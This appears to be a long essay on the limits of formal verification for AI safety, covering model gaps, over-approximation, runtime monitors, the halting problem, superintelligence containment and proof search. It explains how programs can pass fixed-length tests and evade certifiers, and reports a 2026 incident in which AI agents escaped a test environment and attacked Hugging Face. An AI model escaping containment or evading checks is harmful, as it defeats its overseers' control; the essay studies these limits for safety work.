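Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, concluded that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks proof lets us abandon testing altogether. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein what was left to test in seL4, the verified operating-system kernel. Klein's list included code the proof assumes is correct, configurations the proof doesn't cover, timing, and whether the kernel's interface is what people intended.

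Britain's Ministry of Defence designed the Viper microprocessor for uses such as aviation and nuclear power plant control, and the chip's sellers advertised it as verified. Cohn, who had done the proofs, described what this amounted to in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989). The proofs related a fairly abstract description of the chip to an even more abstract one, and the last part of the comparison was unfinished. Neither description covered transistors, electrical effects or timing, where Cohn thought unsuspected errors were particularly likely.

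Cohn found errors in the descriptions but not in the chips themselves, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents and had started before the proofs began. Cohn also swapped the names of two lines when translating a diagram of the chip into logic. The proof assistant accepted the wrong version, and Cohn derived plausible results from it before noticing the mistake by chance. A common language for designers, manufacturers and verifiers would remove many such errors, and Cohn expected one to come. Even with such a language, it would still be impossible to prove theorems about the silicon itself.

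### Bodies, brains and a landing on Mars

The model of Viper was close to the physical chip because engineers had designed the chip to behave as described. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argues that the gap between model and object is enormous for the AI threats that worry people, such as an engineered virus, and that no one will close it soon.

Part of the argument is that biology has nothing like a complete set of rules. Dickson says that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a human body over years. In 2022 a leading group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, a "minimal" one of two billion atoms chosen to keep the work manageable. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the gap is something like a thousand years of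 progress in microbiology, and that the function of about 40 per cent of human RNA is unknown.

Even with perfect rules, a simulation needs a starting state. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain after several years of work. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to proofread it.

Dickson's other main example is the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the onboard software, and the landing succeeded. But they had not proved anything about the landing, or about what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis programming faults account for about 20 per cent of the risk. If perfect software removed that fifth and nothing else changed, the failure rate would drop from 50 to 40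 per cent, which is a worthwhile improvement but far from a guarantee that the rover will land.

Dickson also asks why, if safety proofs about physical systems were practical, nobody has one for a drone or a self-driving car, where one would be worth a fortune. The lack of such proofs is decent evidence that they have been impractical so far, but weaker evidence that they will remain so, since producing formal proofs has rapidly been getting easier.

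### Does known physics close the gap?

Omohundro replied to Dickson online that people do have a complete formal theory of everyday physics. He drew on the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary experience. These theories cover energies up to about 10^11 electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Some cosmic rays exceed that range, including one in 1991 with 3.2 × 10^20 electronvolts, but Omohundro thought an adversary would find such particles extremely hard to produce.

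One critic in the same discussion replied that nobody knows what the Standard Model implies about turbulence or manufacturing, because the calculations are far too large. Physicists use one set of approximations for optical fibres and another for friction, and often take them from experiments at the scale they care about. Engineers overbuild to damp the effects they can't model. The critic doubted that someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could predict what ice does under high pressure.

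A participant who had worked on molecular simulations thought this was too pessimistic. Supercomputers can simulate roughly two protons or neutrons from the basic equations, and an oxygen nucleus has 16, so any calculation about water has to start from a simplified nucleus. But physicists know what the simplification leaves out and roughly how much it matters. They also don't just adjust their methods until the answers look right. For decades the standard method of calculating the band gap of semiconductors gave values that everyone knew were too small, and the field did not accept ad hoc corrections.

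On verification, the critic seems to have the stronger argument. Carroll claims that no everyday experiment will overturn the fundamental laws. That can be true even if nobody can derive a particular pump's maximum flow from those laws. An engineer gets that number from the manufacturer or by measuring it.

Omohundro had two other arguments that don't need such a derivation. The first is that one can prove things about a physical model without simulating it. For example, a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k obeys m·a = −k·x, where x is its displacement and a its acceleration. If v is its velocity, its energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² changes at the rate v(m·a + k·x), which is 0. Since ½mv² can't be negative, ½kx² never exceeds E, so the displacement never exceeds √(2E/k), however long the weight swings. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and an energy of 2 joules, that limit is 20 centimetres.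 Another commenter doubted that large neural networks obey any such neat law. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still constrain it.

The second argument was about bridges. The world has about 5 million, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. Engineers keep them rare with design rules, and one could write those rules in Lean and prove that a given design follows them. But the belief that compliant bridges stay up would still depend on engineers' experiments and long experience. This is quite good evidence, and Fetzer said it was the only kind available.

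### Making the model wider

The weight on the spring stays within 20 centimetres even if nobody has measured the friction, because friction only removes energy. More generally, a model can be inexact as long as it allows everything the world might do.

A model of this kind is an *over-approximation*. Suppose the pump's data sheet gives a maximum of 3 litres a step, but the engineer doesn't fully trust it and writes 4 into the model. The new relation R′ contains every pair in R and some more, so every run of the old model is also a run of the new one. If no run of the new model reaches a bad state, no run of the old one does. The real tank doesn't reach one either, provided its inflow is always between 0 and 4 litres a step.

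The price is a worse bound. The pump can be on at a given step only if the level one step earlier was at most 90. The highest level with the pump on is therefore 90 + 4 = 94, and the water can rise once more before the pump goes off, to 98. That is still below 100. For a maximum rise of d litres, the highest level is 90 + 2d:

| Maximum rise in the model (litres a step) | Highest level the model allows |
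| --- | --- |
| 3 | 96 |
| 4 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 |
| 6 | 102 |

The engineer can therefore be wrong about the pump by two-thirds and the proof still succeeds. If the engineer assumes 6 litres, the proof fails, even if the real pump never delivers more than 3.

Nora Ammann's reply to Dickson, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), relies mainly on the idea that a proof needs its model's claims to be true but not precise. Ammann, who co-wrote the framework paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, accepts that the framework's guarantees are about a model. But a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature.

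The same reasoning weakens Dickson's point about initial conditions. The tank's model starts at exactly 0 litres, but suppose the engineer knows only that the level is somewhere from 0 to 90 litres and that the pump may be on or off. By the same argument, the highest level the model allows is still 96. Complete data therefore matter much less for proving that the level stays under a limit than for predicting exactly what will happen.

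An engineer who doesn't know exactly how likely each rise is can also specify a range of probabilities and prove a bound that holds for all of them. Ammann gives the example of a guarantee that a subsystem has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 15 degrees. Dickson contrasted proofs that set failure rates at zero with mere estimates, but a proof can also establish an upper bound on a probability.

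Widening the model uses up the margin, though, and some problems have none. A model in which any unfamiliar virus might be deadly over-approximates biology, but it is useless because it rules out every new sequence, including the harmless ones that people want to make. A model that could clear the harmless sequences would require the biological knowledge that Dickson says is missing. Over-approximation works well for tanks, and probably for bridges and aircraft, because engineers know the relevant quantities to within a factor and can build in slack.

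### What nobody put in the model

Widening also works only on what the model already contains. The tank's model has a number for the pump's inflow, so the engineer can raise it. Suppose the lid is loose and it rains. The model doesn't include rain, so its water level can only fall or stay the same when the pump is off. If the real tank stands at 96 litres and rain adds 1 litre a step, it reaches 101 in five steps. Raising the pump's maximum inflow in the model from 3 to 4 or 5 does not account for this rise.

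The moon at Thule was an omission of this type. Smith describes another in a different American warning system, where a faulty chip put random digits into the count of Soviet missiles and caused a false alert. A proof about a program normally assumes that a stored number stays the same until the program changes it. If the proof instead allowed any number to change at any moment, almost nothing about the program would be provable.

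Engineers can usually handle a fault by changing the design and including the fault in the model, but only after someone has thought of it. The engineer could fit the tank with a second sensor and have the controller run the pump only when both readings are at most 90. If at most one sensor sticks, the other still gives the true level, and the bound of 96 holds again. The model now includes stuck sensors, but it assumes that both won't stick at once. Viper's designers did something similar when they made the chip stop if it detected an error in itself, so that several could run together for reliability.

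For faults that nobody has thought of, Ammann proposes a runtime monitor, which compares sensor readings with what the model allows and switches to a more cautious controller when they disagree. Engineers already use such monitors widely. In the tank example, a monitor would raise the alarm as soon as rain raised the level while the pump was off. The cautious controller couldn't do much with the pump already off, but a person could open a drain.

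The monitor would not detect the tank's stuck sensor, because the model allows a rise of 0 litres while the pump is on, and a reading of 50 at every step is consistent with that. If the engineer had assumed a rise of at least 1 litre, the monitor would have caught the fault after one step, but that assumption might be false for a weak pump. A model that allows more behaviours is more likely to be true of the tank, but fewer observations contradict it, so the monitor can detect fewer faults.

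If the theorem is correct, the level exceeds 100 only when the tank does something that the model excludes, so the probability of an overflow is at most the probability that some assumption of the model fails. If that probability is 1 in 10,000 per year, proving more about the same model cannot lower it. Estimating it requires testing sensors and examining the record of similar tanks. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) similarly connects proof with failure rates through the probability that a piece of software is perfect.

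Ammann argues that any method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes people write them down. That seems right, and it is an advantage over leaving them unstated, but the list may still be incomplete.

### Saying what you want

The specification so far, that the level must not exceed 100, has been easy to write, but it is incomplete. A controller that never turns the pump on satisfies it while the tank stays empty, so someone also has to specify that people get their water.

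Smith uses arithmetic to show that a program can provably meet its specification and still not do what its owner wanted. The owner wants to factorise numbers, and specifies that, given C, the program must produce A and B with A × B = C. A program proved to meet this specification receives 14 and returns 1 and 14. The owner adds that neither A nor B may be 1, and gets −1 and −14. Physical objects are harder to specify. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that fixes its temperature, power consumption, price and volume. The contract would also have to rule out a refrigerator that flings projectiles when someone opens the door, which nobody would think to write down.

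McCarthy proposed two specifications for any program that acts on the world. For software that controls landings at an airport, the first would govern the program's messages, requiring it to clear an aircraft to land only after receiving a signal that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. The second would require aircraft to land safely, which also depends on the radar, the radio, the pilots and any aircraft not using the system. One can prove the second from the first only within a theory of how pilots and aircraft behave.

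Accidents seem to come largely from mismatches between the formal model and the world. Nancy Leveson, who had signed the 1989 letter against Fetzer, later wrote, in a column quoted by egdaylight, that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". She added that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other. Smith had written nearly the same thing in 1985.

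In the discussion of Dickson's post, a commenter who described themselves as a great proponent of proof-carrying code gave a harder case. Suppose a program on the internet sends a series of innocent-looking requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in a particular old version of MySQL on someone else's server. A specification could prevent this by forbidding the program to affect anything at all, but then the program would be useless. Otherwise, the specification would have to cover the code of every system the program might reach. Everything in this example is software, whose behaviour one could in principle know exactly. The commenter thought the equivalent for synthetic DNA would be much harder.

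Supporters of the approach reply that the properties they propose are narrower than this. Besides the computer that admits nobody without valid credentials, their examples include a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain listed pathogens. Omohundro wrote in the same discussion that formal methods won't magically find the rules for every safety property someone might want. Another commenter complained that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the real one.

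This reply only partly succeeds. By Dickson's account, Dalrymple and colleagues did hope to prove the broad property, that the risk of harmful use stays below some bound for a given synthesiser and any particular sequence. Nobody has a plausible way to specify "harmful use". The narrow version, checking sequences against a list of pathogens, is feasible and well worth having, but it protects only against the pathogens on the list, and Dickson was mostly worried about new ones.

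For the database, a better solution is to prove that a server keeps to its specification whatever anyone sends it, instead of proving that a program is harmless to every server. The proof then concerns one known piece of software, and the model treats the rest of the internet as "any message at any time", which is about as wide an over-approximation as possible. The commenter who raised the problem agreed that proofs of this sort were within reach of foreseeable techniques. The approach also fits Omohundro's stated aim of making infrastructure safe against attack by AI, rather than proving that an AI will behave well. However, it requires people to replace the old servers, and it has no equivalent for viruses, because nobody can rebuild the human body to a specification.

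## What do the halting problem and Rice's theorem forbid?

An engineer with a perfect model of the tank would still have to prove things about it, and critics object that Turing's halting theorem makes this hopeless for software. The theorem's short proof shows how far its conclusion applies.

### The halting theorem

A program is text, so one program can take another's text as input, as compilers do. A program can also take its own text as input.

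Suppose someone has written a program H that predicts halting. Given the text of any program p and any input x, H always finishes and correctly answers "stops" or "runs forever" for p running on x. Anyone who had H could then write another program, G, which takes the text of a program p and does this:

1. Run H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text.
2. If H answers "stops", loop forever.
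3. If H answers "runs forever", stop.

When G runs on its own text, it loops forever if H answers that it stops, and it stops if H answers that it runs forever. Either way, H is wrong about G. This contradicts the assumption that H is right about every program, so H cannot exist.

For any real program offered as a halting predictor, the same recipe produces a program that the predictor gets wrong, provided the predictor always answers. Its author could patch it by adding G to a list of exceptions, but the patched predictor is a different program, H′, and the recipe produces a new program, G′, that H′ gets wrong.

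### From halting to safety

Turing's 1936 paper asked whether a machine would ever print a given symbol, as Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. This is close to a question about safety, because if the symbol stands for a bad state, the machine is safe exactly when it never prints that symbol.

Suppose the water tank's controller has an extra computer with unlimited memory that runs some program M, one instruction per step. A fixed limit on memory or time would change the question. While M is running, the controller works as before and the level never exceeds 96 litres. If M ever stops, the controller switches the pump on and leaves it on, so the level can pass 100 litres. The tank is therefore safe exactly when M runs forever.

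A procedure that sorted all such tanks into safe and unsafe would therefore determine, for every M, whether M stops. No procedure can do that, so none can sort all such tanks. Logicians call this kind of argument a *reduction* because it turns every case of a problem known to be unsolvable into a case of the new one.

According to Kang and Kim, the reduction requires two things of a specification. First, at least one program must violate it, since otherwise "safe" is the right answer for every program. Second, running M beforehand must neither cause a violation nor prevent the one that comes afterwards. Both assumptions hold for the tank and for most requirements people would write down.

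### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the difficulty extends far beyond halting. His theorem covers every non-trivial property that depends only on the function a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For any such property, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

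Doubling the input is an example. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M, ignores the result, and then doubles its own input. If M stops, the new program doubles its input. If M runs forever, the new program never returns anything. So anyone who could decide which programs double their input could also decide which programs stop. The same construction works for any property that a program which never returns anything lacks. If a program that never returns anything has the property, the construction works for the opposite property.

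Rice's theorem applies only to non-trivial properties of the function a program computes, a condition people often leave out. Other non-trivial properties of programs can be decidable. For example, one can decide whether a program has fewer than 100 lines by counting them, and whether it stops within 1,000 steps by running it for 1,000 steps.

The tank's safety depends on the levels it reaches along the way, so it isn't a property of a function from inputs to outputs either. Kang and Kim therefore don't apply Rice's theorem to it. They show that safety is still undecidable by a direct reduction from the halting problem, which requires reasoning about the program's run.

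### One checker for every program, or one proof for one program

A checker is a program that always answers "safe" or "unsafe". The reduction shows that every checker gets some program wrong. That program may differ from one checker to the next, so the result doesn't imply that a single program defeats every checker, as people often assume. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

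Undecidability only makes sense for a class of programs and a procedure that has to handle all of them, so it can't be a property of a single program. For any one program, either a checker that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" is correct. That is enough to make the question decidable for that program, though neither checker is useful, since you may not know which one is correct.

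We can work out what even the program G from Turing's proof does. If H is a real predictor that always answers, we can run H on G, and G will do the opposite of whatever H predicts.

An engineer needs a proof about one system, not just a lucky guess. Many tanks with the extra computer have easy proofs. If M is a loop that jumps back to its own start, M never stops and the tank is safe. If M subtracts 1 from a whole number until it reaches 0, M stops and the tank is unsafe. A class of systems can be undecidable even though most of the members people care about have easy proofs.

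Kang and Kim compare this to mathematics, where no procedure decides which sentences are theorems, but mathematicians prove theorems anyway. Undecidability implies that any single sound formal system will be unable to prove some safe programs safe, but it gives no reason to think a pump controller is one of them.

Turing's theorem concerns a checker that is fixed in advance and must then handle any program. An engineer picks the program first and then looks for an argument about it, so the halting problem does not refute the design claim.

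### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) made the reduction famous in an AI setting with *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the best human minds. They imagine a function Harm(R, D), which decides whether program R will harm humans when it runs on input D, and a controller that blocks R exactly when the answer is yes. They then define a program, HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary Turing machine T on an input I and then executes an explicit instruction to harm humans. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops on I, so a working Harm function would solve the halting problem.

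To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, with the state of the world as its input. They conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem in every instance. They accept that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero, but consider formal verification unusable for this purpose because it works only on highly restricted classes of programs.

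The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied a month after publication, because press summaries had presented the result as a refutation of safe AI design. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but disputes the conclusions people drew from it. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable. No procedure will prove or refute every mathematical statement, but "this does not mean that a proof of Pythagoras' theorem is impossible!" The response also addresses the extra assumption, arguing that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. It concedes that such an AI might still be too complicated to predict in practice.

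The reply is right about the quantifiers, but the extra assumption involves more than whether the program is arbitrary or particular. Undecidability can arise even with a single program if the question covers all its possible inputs. For example, no procedure can tell, for every input, whether an interpreter that runs any program it receives will stop.

A safety requirement, though, covers all inputs in one statement. Suppose the tank's extra computer runs whatever anyone sends it but has no connection to the pump. Nobody can predict in general what that computer will do, but the original proof that the level stays at or below 96 litres still works because it doesn't involve the computer. Running arbitrary programs therefore doesn't by itself make a system impossible to prove safe. Whether a proof is possible depends on which of the programs' actions can affect the outside world, and a useful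 superintelligence would presumably need to affect it more than this computer can.

Alfonseca and colleagues also write that strict containment requires simulating the program. Their theorem doesn't depend on this claim, and a proof about a program doesn't always require simulating it. The argument about the tank, for example, covers every run without simulating any.

### Sound, complete and always finishing

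A verification tool is *sound* if it never accepts a system that violates the specification, and *complete* if it accepts every system that meets it. No safety checker is sound, complete and certain to finish on every program, because such a checker would accept exactly the safe programs and so decide safety, which is undecidable.

An unsound checker can run a program for 1,000 steps and accept it if nothing bad happens. This checker always finishes and accepts every safe program, but it also accepts programs that first fail at step 1,001.

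A checker can instead give up completeness, for example by accepting only programs whose text contains no instruction that could do harm. It never accepts a harmful program, but it rejects safe programs that contain such an instruction and never reach it. Much of the software that people rely on for safety also gives up completeness, but uses more refined checks. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of eBPF, a system for loading small extension programs into an operating-system kernel. The eBPF verifier rejects any program that it can't prove safe. Proof-carrying code also rejects safe programs if they arrive without a proof.

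Even with unlimited time, no tool can be both sound and complete for safety, although people sometimes say that a tool can have any two of soundness, completeness and termination. Suppose a tool A accepted every safe program and no unsafe one, but might run forever on the unsafe ones. Take the tank whose controller runs M. Run M on one computer and A, applied to the tank, on another. If M stops, the first computer shows it. If M never stops, the tank is safe, and A eventually accepts it. The two computers together would therefore decide whether M stops, which no program can do for every M, so A can't exist.

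| Tool | Accepts unsafe programs? | Accepts every safe program? | Always finishes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run for 1,000 steps, accept if nothing bad happens | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Accept if the text contains no harmful instruction | None | No | Yes |
| Search through all possible proofs, accept when a safety proof turns up | None, if the formal system is sound | No | No |

Proof search is the most useful of the three for a carefully designed system, although it looks worst in the table because it is incomplete and may never finish. It is useful because it can accept a program that contains a potentially harmful instruction, such as a command to switch on a pump, and uses it correctly. If the search finds no proof after a week, the engineer can stop it and change the design.

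### Watching finds violations and never safety

As with the traffic light, a finite recording can show that a program is unsafe but not that it is safe, because the next step might be unsafe even after a million safe ones. Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

Pérez-Acle turned this into a theorem about a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for allowing programs and another for refusing them, and every verdict needs a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. For the rule "never perform the forbidden operation", there is an exact rulebook for refusing programs. The certificate is the number of steps after which the program performs the operation, and the machine checks it by running the program for that many steps. There is no exact rulebook for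 allowing programs, by the argument about the tool A.

Neither rulebook can be exact for two other rules, confidentiality and responsiveness. Confidentiality requires a program to publish the same sequence whichever of two secrets it holds. Sequences that agree so far may differ later, and one that is shorter than the other may still catch up. Responsiveness requires a program to answer every input eventually. Answering some inputs doesn't guarantee answers to the rest, and an input still waiting may get its answer at the next step. To show that nobody can certify all the responsive programs, Pérez-Acle uses a program that, given the number n, runs M for n steps, then answers if M is still running and loops forever if M has stopped. This program answers every input exactly when M never stops.

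In general, evidence can confirm a property of a program's visible behaviour only if a finite record settles it and nothing the program does later can undo it. "Signs a log entry before its first write" is one such property. If some programs keep a rule about visible behaviour and others break it, a program that never does anything visible must fall into one of those two groups. No method can certify every program in that group, because a program that has been silent so far may be about to act.

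Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a safe program that a given sound rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that is valid under the rulebook, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A programmer can always give a program access to its own text. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would find the certificate and perform the forbidden operation, so the rulebook would not be sound. Therefore no certificate exists, the search never ends, and the program is safe. Its length is about that of the rulebook's checking program plus a constant.

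Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of four simple, sound certifiers, one of which accepts any program whose text doesn't contain the forbidden operation. Each program was about 940 characters longer than its certifier. No certifier accepted the program built for it, and none of the four programs misbehaved in 100,000 steps. For anyone who believes that a certifier is sound, the argument that it can't accept its program also proves that the program is safe, so a different checker may accept that program.

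The asymmetry favours attackers, because they need only one input that works and can tell when they have found it. Defenders have to establish a claim about all inputs, which no number of passed tests can do. Kang and Kim use the example of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained together unknown vulnerabilities.

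### A program whose safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes, which Christian Goldbach put to Leonhard Euler in a letter of 1742, gives a very short controller whose safety nobody can currently prove. Pérez-Acle's version opens a safe. For the tank it would be:

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
switch the pump on and leave it on
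```

Each test in the second line finishes, because it has only finitely many pairs of primes to try. The program reaches its last line only if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Suppose the ordinary controller runs the pump while the program searches. The tank is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

Computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture up to 4 × 10^18. It was still officially open in November 2026, as Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh (2026) acknowledge in *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture* before they offer a proof. Their argument treats several counts of primes as roughly equal without bounding the errors, so it doesn't settle the question. Specialists were still working on weaker statements. In October, Li and Liu (2026) proved in *6 powers of 2 in the Linnik–Goldbach problem* that every sufficiently large even number is the sum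 of two primes and at most six powers of 2.

Any claim that a famous problem is open now needs a date. Until recently the Riemann hypothesis, about how the primes are distributed, would have been an equally good example, since it has an equivalent form that a program can test one whole number at a time. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, written with the AI model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed it the next day. A controller that jams the pump on when it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis is therefore safe, and people can now prove it, although the controller's code has not changed.

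Testing could not have shown that. Pérez-Acle ran the Goldbach program, which checks one even number per step, in tests of 10 to one million steps, and it passed them all. The longest test reached 2,000,004. For comparison, a program built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million failed at step 1,001.

### How often do ordinary programs cause trouble?

The Goldbach controller is artificial, and CSER wrote that making a program unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort". Pérez-Acle measured this with programs for a simple machine with a few whole-number registers. Its instructions load, copy, compare, count up or down, jump, publish a value, return, or perform the forbidden operation. To avoid relying on timeouts, Pérez-Acle labelled a program only when its text was conclusive or when something conclusive happened as it ran, such as stopping or returning to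 an earlier configuration. The error counts leave out the unlabelled programs.

One experiment ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions that used two registers and the constants 0 and 1. Every unsafe program misbehaved by its sixth step, so an eight-step test correctly classified every program as safe or unsafe. Sound methods, which abstain when they have no conclusive evidence, correctly settled the safety question for 98.2 per cent of the programs.

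The other experiment used 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, with three registers and constants from 0 to 7. Of these, 1.6 per cent were unsafe. The eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4 but 30.2 per cent of those of length 24. At length 24, a 16-step test missed 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent. Across all lengths, 64-step tests missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

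Longer tests did not help as much with confidentiality. At every test length from 64 steps up, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs, depending on program length. All the wrongly rejected programs that Pérez-Acle examined at the longer test lengths output the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so the two sequences so far never matched when the test stopped.

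These figures are reassuring about accidents and say almost nothing about attacks. Consider a program of four instructions for the same machine:

1. Load 1,000,000 into a register.
2. If the register is 0, go to line 4; otherwise subtract 1.
3. Go back to line 2.
4. Perform the forbidden operation.

It passes every test shorter than about two million steps. The only reason it isn't among the 483,641 short programs is that they couldn't load a number larger than 1. The random programs couldn't load a number larger than 7, and although a few nested loops can build a large number from small ones, random instructions rarely form such loops. Someone who wants to get past a test of known length can write such a program in a minute. Leaving out the unsettled programs also removes some of the hardest cases, such as a program that would misbehave only after a very long run. Pérez-Acle similarly concludes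 that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones, and warns that the figures don't estimate how deployed AI agents behave.

The programs engineers write aren't random either. They contain long loops and large constants for good reasons, so late failures could be more common among them than in these samples. We can't estimate the difference from the simulations.

### Would a much better AI change this?

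AI systems have become very good at finding proofs, but Kang and Kim proved that Turing's theorem would still apply to even better ones. They consider a loop in which a *proposer* offers candidates one after another and a *verifier* checks each in finite time. The proposer can be any program that always produces its next candidate, including a trained neural network. For proofs in Lean, the candidates are proof scripts and the verifier is the kernel. The loop answers "yes" as soon as a candidate passes, and "no" if none has passed after a set number of tries, which may depend on the problem.

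Every "yes" is right, however bad the proposer is, because the verifier has checked it. But if the question is undecidable, the loop answers "no" to infinitely many problems that do have an answer. If there were only 40 such problems, someone could list them in a table and have the loop answer "yes" to them. The corrected loop would always finish and always be right, so it would decide an undecidable question, which is impossible.

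This argument doesn't depend on how clever the proposer is. It applies to a program that lists every possible text in alphabetical order and to a model trained on every proof ever written. Random guessing doesn't help either, since Pérez-Acle shows that if a randomised checker were right about each program with probability at least two-thirds, one could turn it into an ordinary checker that is always right.

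With the same computing resources, a better proposer finds more of the answers that exist, which is what an engineer wants from it. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, by an internal model that had received about 4,000 problems. When the model finds no proof, the problem may have none, or the model may have stopped just before trying the right candidate.

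The title of Kang and Kim's paper refers to this difference. A Σ₁ statement says that something exists that passes a finite check, such as a proof or an exploit. A Π₁ statement says that nothing passes such a check, or that everything does, as in "no input makes this program misbehave". One example proves a Σ₁ statement, while a Π₁ statement needs a proof. But "a safety proof exists" is itself a Σ₁ statement, so a search can settle it by finding a proof, which then establishes the Π₁ statement that the program is safe.

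The harm from a failed search depends on what people do next. If they look for exploits, find none, and put the system into service, any exploit the search missed is still there for an attacker to find. If they look for a safety proof, find none, and keep the system switched off, as proof-carrying code requires, they may have to rewrite a design that was safe.

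## Does every safe system have a proof, and is every proved system safe?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if no proof of a safety property exists, "there must be a way to violate it", and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way. They infer this from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 and the fact that even the largest computers have only finitely many states. On their view, rewriting a system that has no safety proof is not wasteful, because the system is not safe. This argument is the first step in their case that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI.

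### What the completeness theorem says

Gödel's *completeness theorem* connects proofs with models of the axioms. In logic, a model is a structure in which the axioms are true. For example, suppose we have two axioms about a relation "comes before": nothing comes before itself, and if a comes before b and b comes before c, then a comes before c. The whole numbers and the fractions, each in their usual order, are both models of these axioms.

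The sentence "if a comes before b, then b does not come before a" is true in every model of the two axioms. It also has a proof, because if each came before the other, a would come before itself. The sentence "whenever a comes before b, something lies between them" is true of the fractions but false of the whole numbers, since nothing lies between 3 and 4. The axioms can neither prove nor refute it, because anything they prove is true in every model.

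By the completeness theorem for first-order logic, any sentence that is true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms, so a sentence with no proof is false in at least one model of the axioms. In first-order logic, "for every" ranges over the objects in a structure but not over all sets of those objects. ZFC is a first-order theory, so the theorem applies to it.

Tegmark and Omohundro's conclusion needs another assumption. Suppose ZFC can't prove that a certain tank never overflows. By the completeness theorem, the tank overflows in some model of ZFC. This shows a flaw in the actual tank only if whatever happens in a model of ZFC can also happen in the tank itself. That assumption is false for programs with unlimited memory.

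### A safe tank that ZFC cannot prove safe

In the earlier tank example, an extra computer runs a program M, and the controller jams the pump on if M ever stops. Suppose M lists all the theorems of ZFC by applying ZFC's rules in every possible way, and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. The tank is safe exactly when ZFC is *consistent*, meaning that its axioms don't lead to a contradiction. By Gödel's *second incompleteness theorem*, from 1931, no consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, the tank never overflows, but ZFC can't prove that it never will.

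Such programs can be quite short. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presents one as a 7,910-state Turing machine, the simple kind of computer that Turing described in 1936. It looks for a counterexample to a statement in graph theory instead of listing theorems, and it relies on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. Later machines look for a proof of 0 = 1 directly. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known by 21 October 2026 had 215 states, with a formal proof in Rocq written with Claude. A machine of that size has 430 instructions, one for each state and each of two symbols.

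A proof in Rocq has settled the behaviour of every Turing machine with five states or fewer. The smallest machine whose behaviour ZFC can't settle therefore has between 6 and 215 states, and Aaronson has conjectured that 20 are enough. People built all the known examples on purpose, and none of them controls a real device such as a pump.

The completeness theorem implies that M stops in some model of ZFC, even though the real M never does. Let s be the step at which it stops in that model. It can't be step 5, because a step-by-step calculation in ZFC proves that M is still running after five steps, and everything ZFC proves is true in all of its models. The same argument rules out every other ordinary number, so s is larger than all of them. Logicians call s a *non-standard number*.

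The completeness theorem provides such a number. We can add a new name, c, to ZFC, with an endless list of axioms saying that c is a whole number, c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any proof of a contradiction would have finitely many lines, so it could use only finitely many of the new axioms, perhaps those up to c > 5,000. Those can't cause a contradiction unless ZFC already has one, because c could be 5,001. So if ZFC is consistent, ZFC with all the new axioms is consistent too, and by the completeness theorem it has a model. In that model, c passes every test for being a whole number that can be stated in ZFC, and it is larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest.

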